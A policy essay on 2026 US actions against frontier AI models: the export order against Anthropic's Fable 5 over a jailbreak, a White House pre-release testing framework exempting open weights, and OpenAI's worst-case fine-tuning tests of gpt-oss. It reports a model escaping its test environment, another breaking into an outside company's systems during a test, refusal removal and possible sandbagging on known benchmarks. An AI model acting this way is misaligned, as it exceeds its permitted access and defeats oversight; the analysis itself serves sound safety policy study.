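- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can find or obtain it

The first criterion is close to marginal risk, and Amazon's finding would probably score low on it.

### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

The government has not published its evidence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays its case as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort.

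Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a sufficiently broad jailbreak of Fable 5's filters would give the public the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow. It consisted mainly of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it, which is routine defensive work. Fable 5's filters block a wide margin of probably harmless requests as a precaution, and Anthropic said the technique got only requests in that margin past the filters. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

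This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report added little to what attackers already had. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because a test that Haiku 4.5 can pass provides little information about the hard tasks on which Fable 5 is far ahead. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities needed for those tasks. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the government has published nothing that contradicts it, and lifted the order after a fix aimed at this one behaviour.

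### Notice, evidence and process

Critics objected to the way the government acted as much as to its reasons. Customers had no warning, though Anthropic had some. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get the company to pause the release. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details about the security concern, and that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

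The letter was also private, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg obtained and published a copy four days later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that such one-off directives leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Other developers could not tell from the order which abilities, or which safeguard failures, would get their own models banned. Ten days earlier the White House had chosen a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and a critic in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accused the administration of bypassing that scheme to use the fastest and least accountable tool it had.

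Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a statute to define that power and a transparent process based on technical facts. Days before the letter arrived, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with outside assessment of the model and protection against political favouritism.

Some people suspected favouritism. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. In August, a federal judge in California found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.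 But a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

Neither ruling was about the export order. There is also some evidence that officials were worried about this class of model, not just one company. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. But OpenAI was not under an order, and it did not have to withdraw a model customers were already using.

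### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls which goods, software and technical information can leave the United States, under the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually publishes rules that apply to every exporter, but it can also privately inform one company by letter that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Commerce has used these "is-informed" letters fairly often, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

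Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two authorities. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives this concern a factual basis. But a risk from Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a programmer in Canada, and Mayer Brown calls the worldwide scope unprecedented.

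Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server and only the answer crosses the border. To cover foreigners already in the United States, the department needed the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as sending it to that person's home country. The rule fits a foreign Anthropic employee fairly well if that employee handles the weights. A customer never sees the weights or the source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to describe the model's answer as a release of the model.

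BIS itself had taken a narrower view in three advisory opinions, which are still on its website. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the regulations, because the provider shipped no software or technology to the user. It added that such a provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, which may help explain why Anthropic had no system for doing so. A January 2011 opinion, one of the three that DeButts (2014) summarises, dealt with deemed exports in cloud computing. The last, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014), found that letting people use programs on a remote server without downloading them was not an export of software, even when the user was a foreign government.

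These opinions do not settle the matter. The 2009 opinion concerned customers who brought their own data and ran set programs on rented machines, and BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. In 2014 it left open the possibility that technology could be exported even if software was not. Commerce could argue that a model that explains how to break into a network supplies something closer to expert advice than to computing power.

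The government could also argue that individual answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes output that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Under that theory, it would not matter whether the customer receives the model, but the theory would more easily justify controlling dangerous answers than banning all answers, including harmless ones. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help produce.

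Distillation is another possible reason to treat access to Claude as a controlled release, since a foreign company that distills the model gains part of the technology through access alone. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

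Congress seems to have doubted that BIS had this power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Together with the three opinions, the bill makes the department's claim over remote access look weak, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

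### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

A customer brought these arguments to court on June 23. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company sued the federal government in Washington in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

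Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion alleged that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, allow. It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which the emergency powers act protects from some controls.

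The case ended without a ruling because Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that companies building on American AI would face the same threat until policymakers set clear rules. Without a ruling, the government could send a similar letter at any time, and the next customer to sue would have to start from the beginning. That suit might also end without a ruling if the new order, like this one, lasted less than three weeks.

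### The AI Diffusion Rule and published weights

The previous administration had tried to control AI models in a different way. In January 2025, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also required a licence for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

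The Diffusion Rule applied to the weights of such a model, so a developer might need a licence to copy them to a data centre abroad. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, stopped foreigners from sending questions to a model whose weights never moved.

The rule never took practical effect. Companies had 120 days to comply, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS does not enforce it. The formal repeal took longer, although some accounts describe the rule as already gone. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review in February 2026. BIS had earlier said that it intended to rescind portions of the framework.

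The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, however much computing power was used to train them. This followed from a general principle of US export law. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology and software fall outside the regulations once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. The exemption covers material in public libraries and papers handed out at open conferences, and model weights on a public website fit the same description.

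The exemption exists partly to protect the free access to information that the First Amendment guarantees. A licence requirement for published material would make the government a censor of what Americans can print. Reddie also explains the exemption for open-weight models on practical grounds, since nobody can contain a file's global distribution after publication. A foreign government can download the file as easily as an American student can, so requiring a licence to send it abroad would mostly burden people who obey the law.

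BIS has made exceptions to this exemption before, keeping control over some published encryption software and over files on the internet that let a machine make a gun. The exemption may also not cover gated downloads. If a developer gives weights only to approved applicants and forbids them to share the file, it has probably not published them under the exemption's wording about passing the material on.

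Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used the exemption for Fable 5 itself, because the model was widely available. That seems harder to defend than the exemption for public weights, because although anyone could buy a subscription to Fable 5, subscribers didn't get a copy of the model to pass on.

### The same letter with public weights

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on June 9, people in many countries would have had three days to download them before Lutnick's letter arrived. The regulations would not have covered the published file, so Commerce would have had no controlled item to demand a licence for. Anthropic might still have obeyed by closing its own service and withdrawing the download, but that would not have affected copies people had already downloaded.

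If the model weights had been downloadable, the remedy, a new classifier on Anthropic's servers, would also have failed. Amazon's jailbreak would hardly have mattered, because users could have run the models without installing a filter.

If the weights had been public, Lutnick also could not have restored access in stages. His list of more than 100 trusted institutions was useful only because Anthropic could keep everyone else out. He would have lost most of his bargaining power too. Anthropic had a strong reason to promise the government early access to future models while its best product was offline, but the government would have had no service to restore in exchange if anyone could download the weights.

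A letter before June 9 might have achieved more, because Anthropic would still have held the only copy, and export law fits unpublished weights better than any other part of an AI model. It is much less clear whether Commerce could lawfully stop an American company from publishing its own work, given the First Amendment principle behind the exemption. The June order did not test this, since Anthropic never proposed to publish anything.

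Customers abroad could see the advantage of a model that such an order cannot switch off. The order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the two models, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from export control risk. Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

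## The White House testing framework and its exemption for open-weight models

Ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set out a milder approach to models that can hack. Developers could let the government test such a model before release, and would not need a licence. Officials completed the detailed rules at the start of August and showed them to a small group of companies, but not to the public. According to people briefed on them, the rules apply to hosted models and exempt open-weight ones, even though the government can do much less about an open-weight model after its release.

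### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The NSA's director decides whether a model is above the threshold, after consulting other officials. The order does not name a single agency to run the tests.

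The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. It gained that role late, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the signed order with a May draft. Yet Commerce had announced new agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

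Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

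The 30 days therefore end when selected partners get the model, not when the public does. A developer that gives the government the full period and then runs a preview for partners could take much more than a month to reach ordinary customers. The May draft would have allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

The scheme is voluntary in that the order does not require developers to submit a model or penalize them for refusing. One clause adds that nothing in the section on testing authorizes a mandatory licence or approval for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. But the clause only limits what officials can do under that section. They keep their powers under other laws, and Commerce soon used its export control powers against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to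 sue if officials held up a model for longer than 30 days.

The order does not distinguish between hosted and open-weight models. The threshold depends only on what a model can do, so a downloadable model with enough hacking ability would exceed it. The framework later introduced the exemption for open-weight models.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the framework existed, and its release on June 26 became an improvised trial of the order. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but after showing officials its plans and the model's abilities, it agreed to start with a limited preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants, around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. The power to approve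 participants would presumably include the power to reject them, but OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether officials had it.

OpenAI kept testing the model during the preview. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. By then the restricted period had lasted 12 days, well within the 30 days the order allows for government access alone.

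OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disputes this. It argues that the export order against Anthropic two weeks earlier implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI must have noticed. The timing supports this argument, as does a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news". Neither proves that officials threatened OpenAI, but a company that has just seen a competitor's best product disappear overnight has good reason to agree to a request.

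In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models. The administration had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry find and fix software flaws. One source expected Gold Eagle to put the White House in charge of approving companies for early access, and CNBC also reported that future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

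Both accounts fit GPT-5.6, because OpenAI made the decision, but at the government's request. The prediction about explicit approval looks too strong, because as of December Anthropic still decided most applications for its restricted models itself.

OpenAI delayed its latest class of tools while officials completed the framework's rules, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The order does not require anyone to announce a review or publish its findings, and the threshold is secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since August, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but the public cannot tell from the published rules whether the NSA's director put any of them above the threshold.

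### What companies saw on August 4

On August 4, White House officials went through the framework with staff from leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. SmarterX, a company that publishes a podcast on AI, says about 12 companies took part. Most public information comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. The table compares their accounts with the order.

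| | Executive order (published) | Framework (as described by people briefed on it) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Exempt |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A review period of up to 30 days before release |
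| Who reviews | Three departments set up the process; the NSA's director decides which models count | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Conditions | Confidentiality, security and protection of intellectual property | Secure storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' use |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so it is unclear which models are covered. Ramkumar's sources were more specific, saying that officials would use performance benchmarks to judge a model's cybersecurity and hacking abilities. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have to work with the administration, while SpaceX and Meta might not need to submit even their closed models. Developers of borderline models have to guess whether they are covered, and industry executives told the Journal that skipping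 the review would be risky if somebody later raised a safety concern.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to public release. This makes the test more realistic, since an early version may behave differently from the released one. It also leaves little time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch.

The limit on employees' use may be one of the more significant conditions. AI companies often use a new model internally for months before they sell it. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that earlier proposals for regulation tended to miss this. If the condition works as described, the government's review would also restrict a developer's own use of an unreleased model, at least for 30 days.

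The White House chose not to publish the framework, although only the benchmarks are classified. An official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there could be good reasons to keep the benchmark secret but saw none for hiding how the programme works. That seems right, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test but would gain no similar advantage from knowing who conducts the review and how long it takes.

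Secrecy also favours the companies that saw the framework in preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Developers of open-weight models told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

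### How far the exemption goes

Reporters agree that the framework exempts American open-weight models, but their accounts differ on foreign ones. Ramkumar describes an exemption for open models "made by U.S. companies". Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the policy would not apply to open models, without limiting the exemption to American ones. According to SmarterX, Bloomberg reported that Chinese open-weight models also appeared to be exempt.

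The difference has little practical effect at present. According to Ramkumar, the White House asks for submissions only from makers of closed American models, so Chinese open-weight models are outside the framework with or without an exemption. Chinese developers also have little reason to volunteer. A source told Axios that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials have considered separate measures for Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an advisory against using them.

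Accounts also differ on how long the exemption will last. According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. A day later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told industry they were considering adding open models to the framework. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (新华网), likewise says that an exempt model might have to undergo review after a leap in ability.

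By mid-August, WIRED's sources were more definite. *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), an account of the WIRED report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites a White House official who expected the framework to include open models within months. These models would be tested before release once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and GPT-5.6.

These reports may be compatible, because officials could promise not to restrict weights that are already public and still ask to test the next open model before its developer publishes it. But if Chinese developers continue to publish the strongest open models, the planned extension of this voluntary American scheme will miss the models that most clearly meet its criterion. By July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 in general performance, according to CNBC.

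### The case for the exemption

The exemption followed a campaign by companies that make or depend on open models. Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models of its own, signed that summer's open letter in favour of open weights. It also campaigned with the newly formed Little Tech Association against restrictions that some officials had suggested imposing on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before the framework meeting. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the campaign was part of the reason for the exemption. But a company could sign a letter in favour of open weights and oppose a ban on open models while still accepting tests before publication.

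The administration seems most concerned about competition with China. According to WIRED, Trump insists that formal regulation would only help China overtake the United States. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, reacted to Kimi K3 by warning that other countries would not follow American rules. A review that applies only to American developers could delay their open models but not Chinese ones, which would give customers who want downloadable weights a reason to choose a Chinese model. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more American open models for this reason.

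That argument would be stronger if the review took longer. A wait of up to 30 days is a real disadvantage, but it is short compared with the months by which AISI thinks open models already trail closed ones. Officials also may not have had a settled plan to promote open weights. Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the government's national security technology strategy, published later in August, lists 12 subfields of AI and autonomy without mentioning open weights.

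The exemption might hurt the developers it is supposed to help. Some officials told WIRED they worried that companies would avoid open models if only closed ones had passed a government review, even when the open ones were cheaper. Smaller developers told Nolan something similar. The same officials also recognised that a 30-day test could hold back development.

A more technical argument is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. A government could certify that a model refuses to help with attacks, and the next day someone could publish a version that does not. MacCarthy cites a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus, and it answered.

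The ease of removing safeguards is a good reason to change a review that only checks refusals, but not to skip testing. The order is about hacking ability, which remains after someone removes the refusals. Testers can disable a model's safeguards themselves and measure what it can do without them, as Thinking Machines did before releasing Inkling. The result would apply to the copies that criminals are likely to use.

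Many publishers are small, which is another reason for caution. A large company can set up secure storage, log every access and keep its staff away from a finished model for a month, but the same conditions could be very expensive for a start-up with one product. The threshold should exclude most such start-ups, though. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be outside the framework, and a small publisher whose model is far below the frontier would have nothing to submit. The exemption also covers Nvidia, one of the largest companies in the world. If cost is the problem, officials could offer small developers a secure facility or a shorter review without exempting everyone who publishes weights.

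### MacCarthy's argument against it

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) agrees with the industry campaign that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he objects to exempting them from safety requirements on that basis.

MacCarthy starts from the premise that ordinary use of open models, like that of closed models, carries significant and foreseeable risks. His example is Kimi K3, which cybersecurity researchers say escaped its test environment. It did not break into anyone else's systems, and he concedes that some of the most disturbing incidents have involved closed models. One case can't establish that the risks are equal, but his argument requires only that open models be capable of the same kinds of misbehaviour.

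He concludes from this that a developer has the same duty to reduce risks whether or not it publishes the weights, which he regards as a separate business decision. Any reason for the government to supervise the safety of closed models would then apply to open ones as well. This argument is convincing for risks that come from a model's abilities, but less so for some of what the government did with GPT-5.6. A staged preview for 20 companies makes sense if the developer controls access, but for an open model it can only delay the publication of the weights.

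MacCarthy answers the argument about removable safeguards by saying that closed models have the same weakness. Customers can weaken a hosted model's refusals through fine-tuning, and distillation can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety features. The comparison is only partly fair, because a provider that offers fine-tuning can still close an abuser's account, and distillation takes a lot of effort and usually copies only part of a model's ability. But MacCarthy's underlying claim doesn't depend on the two cases being equal. He argues that developers should not omit safeguards just because some users will remove them, and many users never try.

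MacCarthy thinks mandatory reviews will be ineffective unless the government can ban a model that fails. He therefore has to explain how a ban on weights could work. The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that people around the world share published weights within minutes, so a ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers while criminals abroad could still download the file.

MacCarthy replies that criminals would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and that a US ban could apply to both. He compares a ban with gun and copyright laws, which governments enforce even though some people break them. A ban would probably reduce use by ordinary companies and casual misusers. But he overstates how much criminals depend on those platforms. People shared LLaMA's weights peer to peer in 2023, and a well-funded group can run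 a model on its own hardware.

Peng's objection concerns weights that are already public. If an American developer submits a model before publication and it fails the tests, the government only has to stop that company from uploading it. That would require a new law, since the June order doesn't authorize this, and the law would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Such a law would still be much easier to enforce than a ban on a file that thousands of people already have.

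Foreign developers remain the hardest case. MacCarthy suggests cooperating with China, which already works with American police against child abuse networks and cyber scam centres. He wants to make access to the US market conditional on a safety review for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. He argues that exempting open models removes an incentive for China to cooperate. The strength of that incentive depends on how much Chinese developers value American customers, and those who publish weights for free may have less revenue to lose than a company that sells a service.

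MacCarthy wants Congress to go further than the White House programme by making the reviews permanent, mandatory and publicly accountable. Someone could accept his reasons for testing open models and still reject the ban, because even a voluntary test would give the developer, the government and defenders a warning before the weights become public.

### Muse Spark

Meta's Muse Spark models show how awkward it is to decide whether to review a model based on how it is released. Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, to customers through its API on July 9. On August 5, Meta disclosed that the model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The testing firm Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, accidentally giving the model internet access. The model found and exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, then made unauthorized changes. Irregular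 stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox and, according to Nolan, compared the incident to a similar mistake that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

MacCarthy wrote eight days after Meta's disclosure, when Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He argued that it made no sense to exempt version 1.2 from the testing that version 1.1 should undergo just because it would be downloadable. If version 1.2 could also attack outside systems, customers running their own copies would be at least as hard to supervise as Meta's API customers.

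Meta did not publish the weights for Muse Spark 1.2 when it launched the model. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, customers could use it only through Meta's API and coding tool. Meta does offer a separate open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, for agents that run locally.

This outcome weakens MacCarthy's example of a dangerous model escaping review, but it shows another problem with the exemption. Before a release, the government can rely only on what the developer says about the form it will take. Under the reported definition, Muse Spark 1.2 would have been exempt while Meta planned to publish it and potentially subject to review once Meta decided to keep it hosted, even though the model hadn't changed. A developer could also pass a review with a hosted model and publish its weights six months later. If the reviewers had assumed that the developer's filters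 would stay in place, they would have tested something quite different from what people downloaded.

The example has limits. Meta released version 1.1 before the framework existed, and Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's closed models might fall below the threshold anyway. A government review might not have prevented the breach, since the immediate cause was a testing firm's mistake. But the breach shows that the model could find and exploit a weakness in a real system when it had a connection, and publishing the weights would not reduce that ability.

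It therefore makes more sense for the government to choose which models to review based on their abilities, and how to review them based on how they will be released. For a hosted model, reviewers can test the whole service, including its filters, and rely on the developer to correct some problems later. For an open-weight model, they should assume that users will remove the refusals and fine-tune it on harmful material, and they should want stronger evidence before publication because no later correction will reach every copy. If the results are worrying, the developer can host the model first while defenders fix the flaws the model finds. Under the extension described to WIRED, review of open models would also depend on ability, but the developer of a dangerous model could still decline the test and publish the weights.

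## gpt-oss and the testing of a model before its weights are published

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It had to find any dangerous ability before the release, because it could not withdraw the files afterwards. It tested the larger model in the form people would download, then trained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible and tested those too. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI ran these tests and describe them in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

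### Testing the copy an attacker would make

Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated potential harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this covers only the released version, and a determined attacker will modify the model before using it.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That upper limit makes sense, since a group able to train a model of this quality would gain little from downloading one. OpenAI then took the attacker's role, using the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models.

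OpenAI first used a modest amount of extra training to remove gpt-oss's refusals. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests. Next, OpenAI trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another to be as good as possible at hacking. The biology version learned to use a web browser as it worked and was trained on specialist data. The third danger covered by the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous abilities, is self-improvement. OpenAI skipped it because it thought gpt-oss was far from that threshold and that a little more training would not change this.

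OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) to estimate marginal risk, and with its own hosted model o3 to check the absolute level of danger. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the worst version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below that level too.

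### Biology

The table gives the results for the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained for biology.

| Test | What it covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
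| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment went wrong | Worse | Clearly better |

On the Gryphon test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above 20%, which OpenAI uses as an approximate score for human experts. A developer that tested only the released model would have recorded no risk on this test.

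The retrained model still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had created training data specifically for that skill. TroubleshootingBench, which tests it, is probably the hardest of the four benchmarks to pass from memory, because biologists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. They then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. Models did better on tacit knowledge, where the best came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

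OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about as high as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because OpenAI did not give the other models the same hostile training. A fairer comparison is between the released gpt-oss, without a browser, and the other models as released. On most tests, at least one of the others already scored at or near the same level.

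### Hacking

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking competition puzzles where the player breaks into a deliberately weak program to find hidden text. It kept a professional-level set for the final test. The trained version did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 scored higher than both. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where a model has to combine several steps into one attack. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded in any of them without hints.

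Hostile training had helped in biology mostly by removing refusals and improving the model's use of the browser. Neither mattered much for hacking, because the original gpt-oss had never refused a request in the hacking tests and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. Most of the model's hacking failures also came from a lack of general competence. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon.

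### The decision to publish

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available to attackers but would not substantially advance them. They thought the marginal risk was small overall, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The evidence supports that decision, but by a smaller margin than the summary suggests. The retrained model scored about the same as o3 on the SecureBio tests, so the conclusion depends heavily on o3 being safely below the High threshold. In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had treated a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold was only about one product generation away.

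OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases, reasoning that it could do little after publishing the weights. Irreversibility seems at least as good a reason to worry about absolute risk, since a mistake would be permanent even if other developers had made it first. Wallace and colleagues partly accept this, and they share the worry that small increases in risk across many releases add up.

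### A fixed model and improving tools

The weights of gpt-oss have not changed since August 2025, but the software and data people can use with them have improved. OpenAI tested the model with only basic tools, and Wallace and colleagues note that other researchers had got better results from software that keeps track of a task and delegates parts of it. Such software could help with the poor planning that limited gpt-oss in the hacking tests. An attacker today could also fine-tune gpt-oss on answers from models that did not exist when OpenAI tested it.

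Repeated attempts can partly make up for a model's lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. They thought that many attempts would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system, but might be feasible for someone searching open-source code on their own machines. A search on that scale no longer seems unlikely, since Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview, a far stronger model, about a thousand times in its search of OpenBSD.

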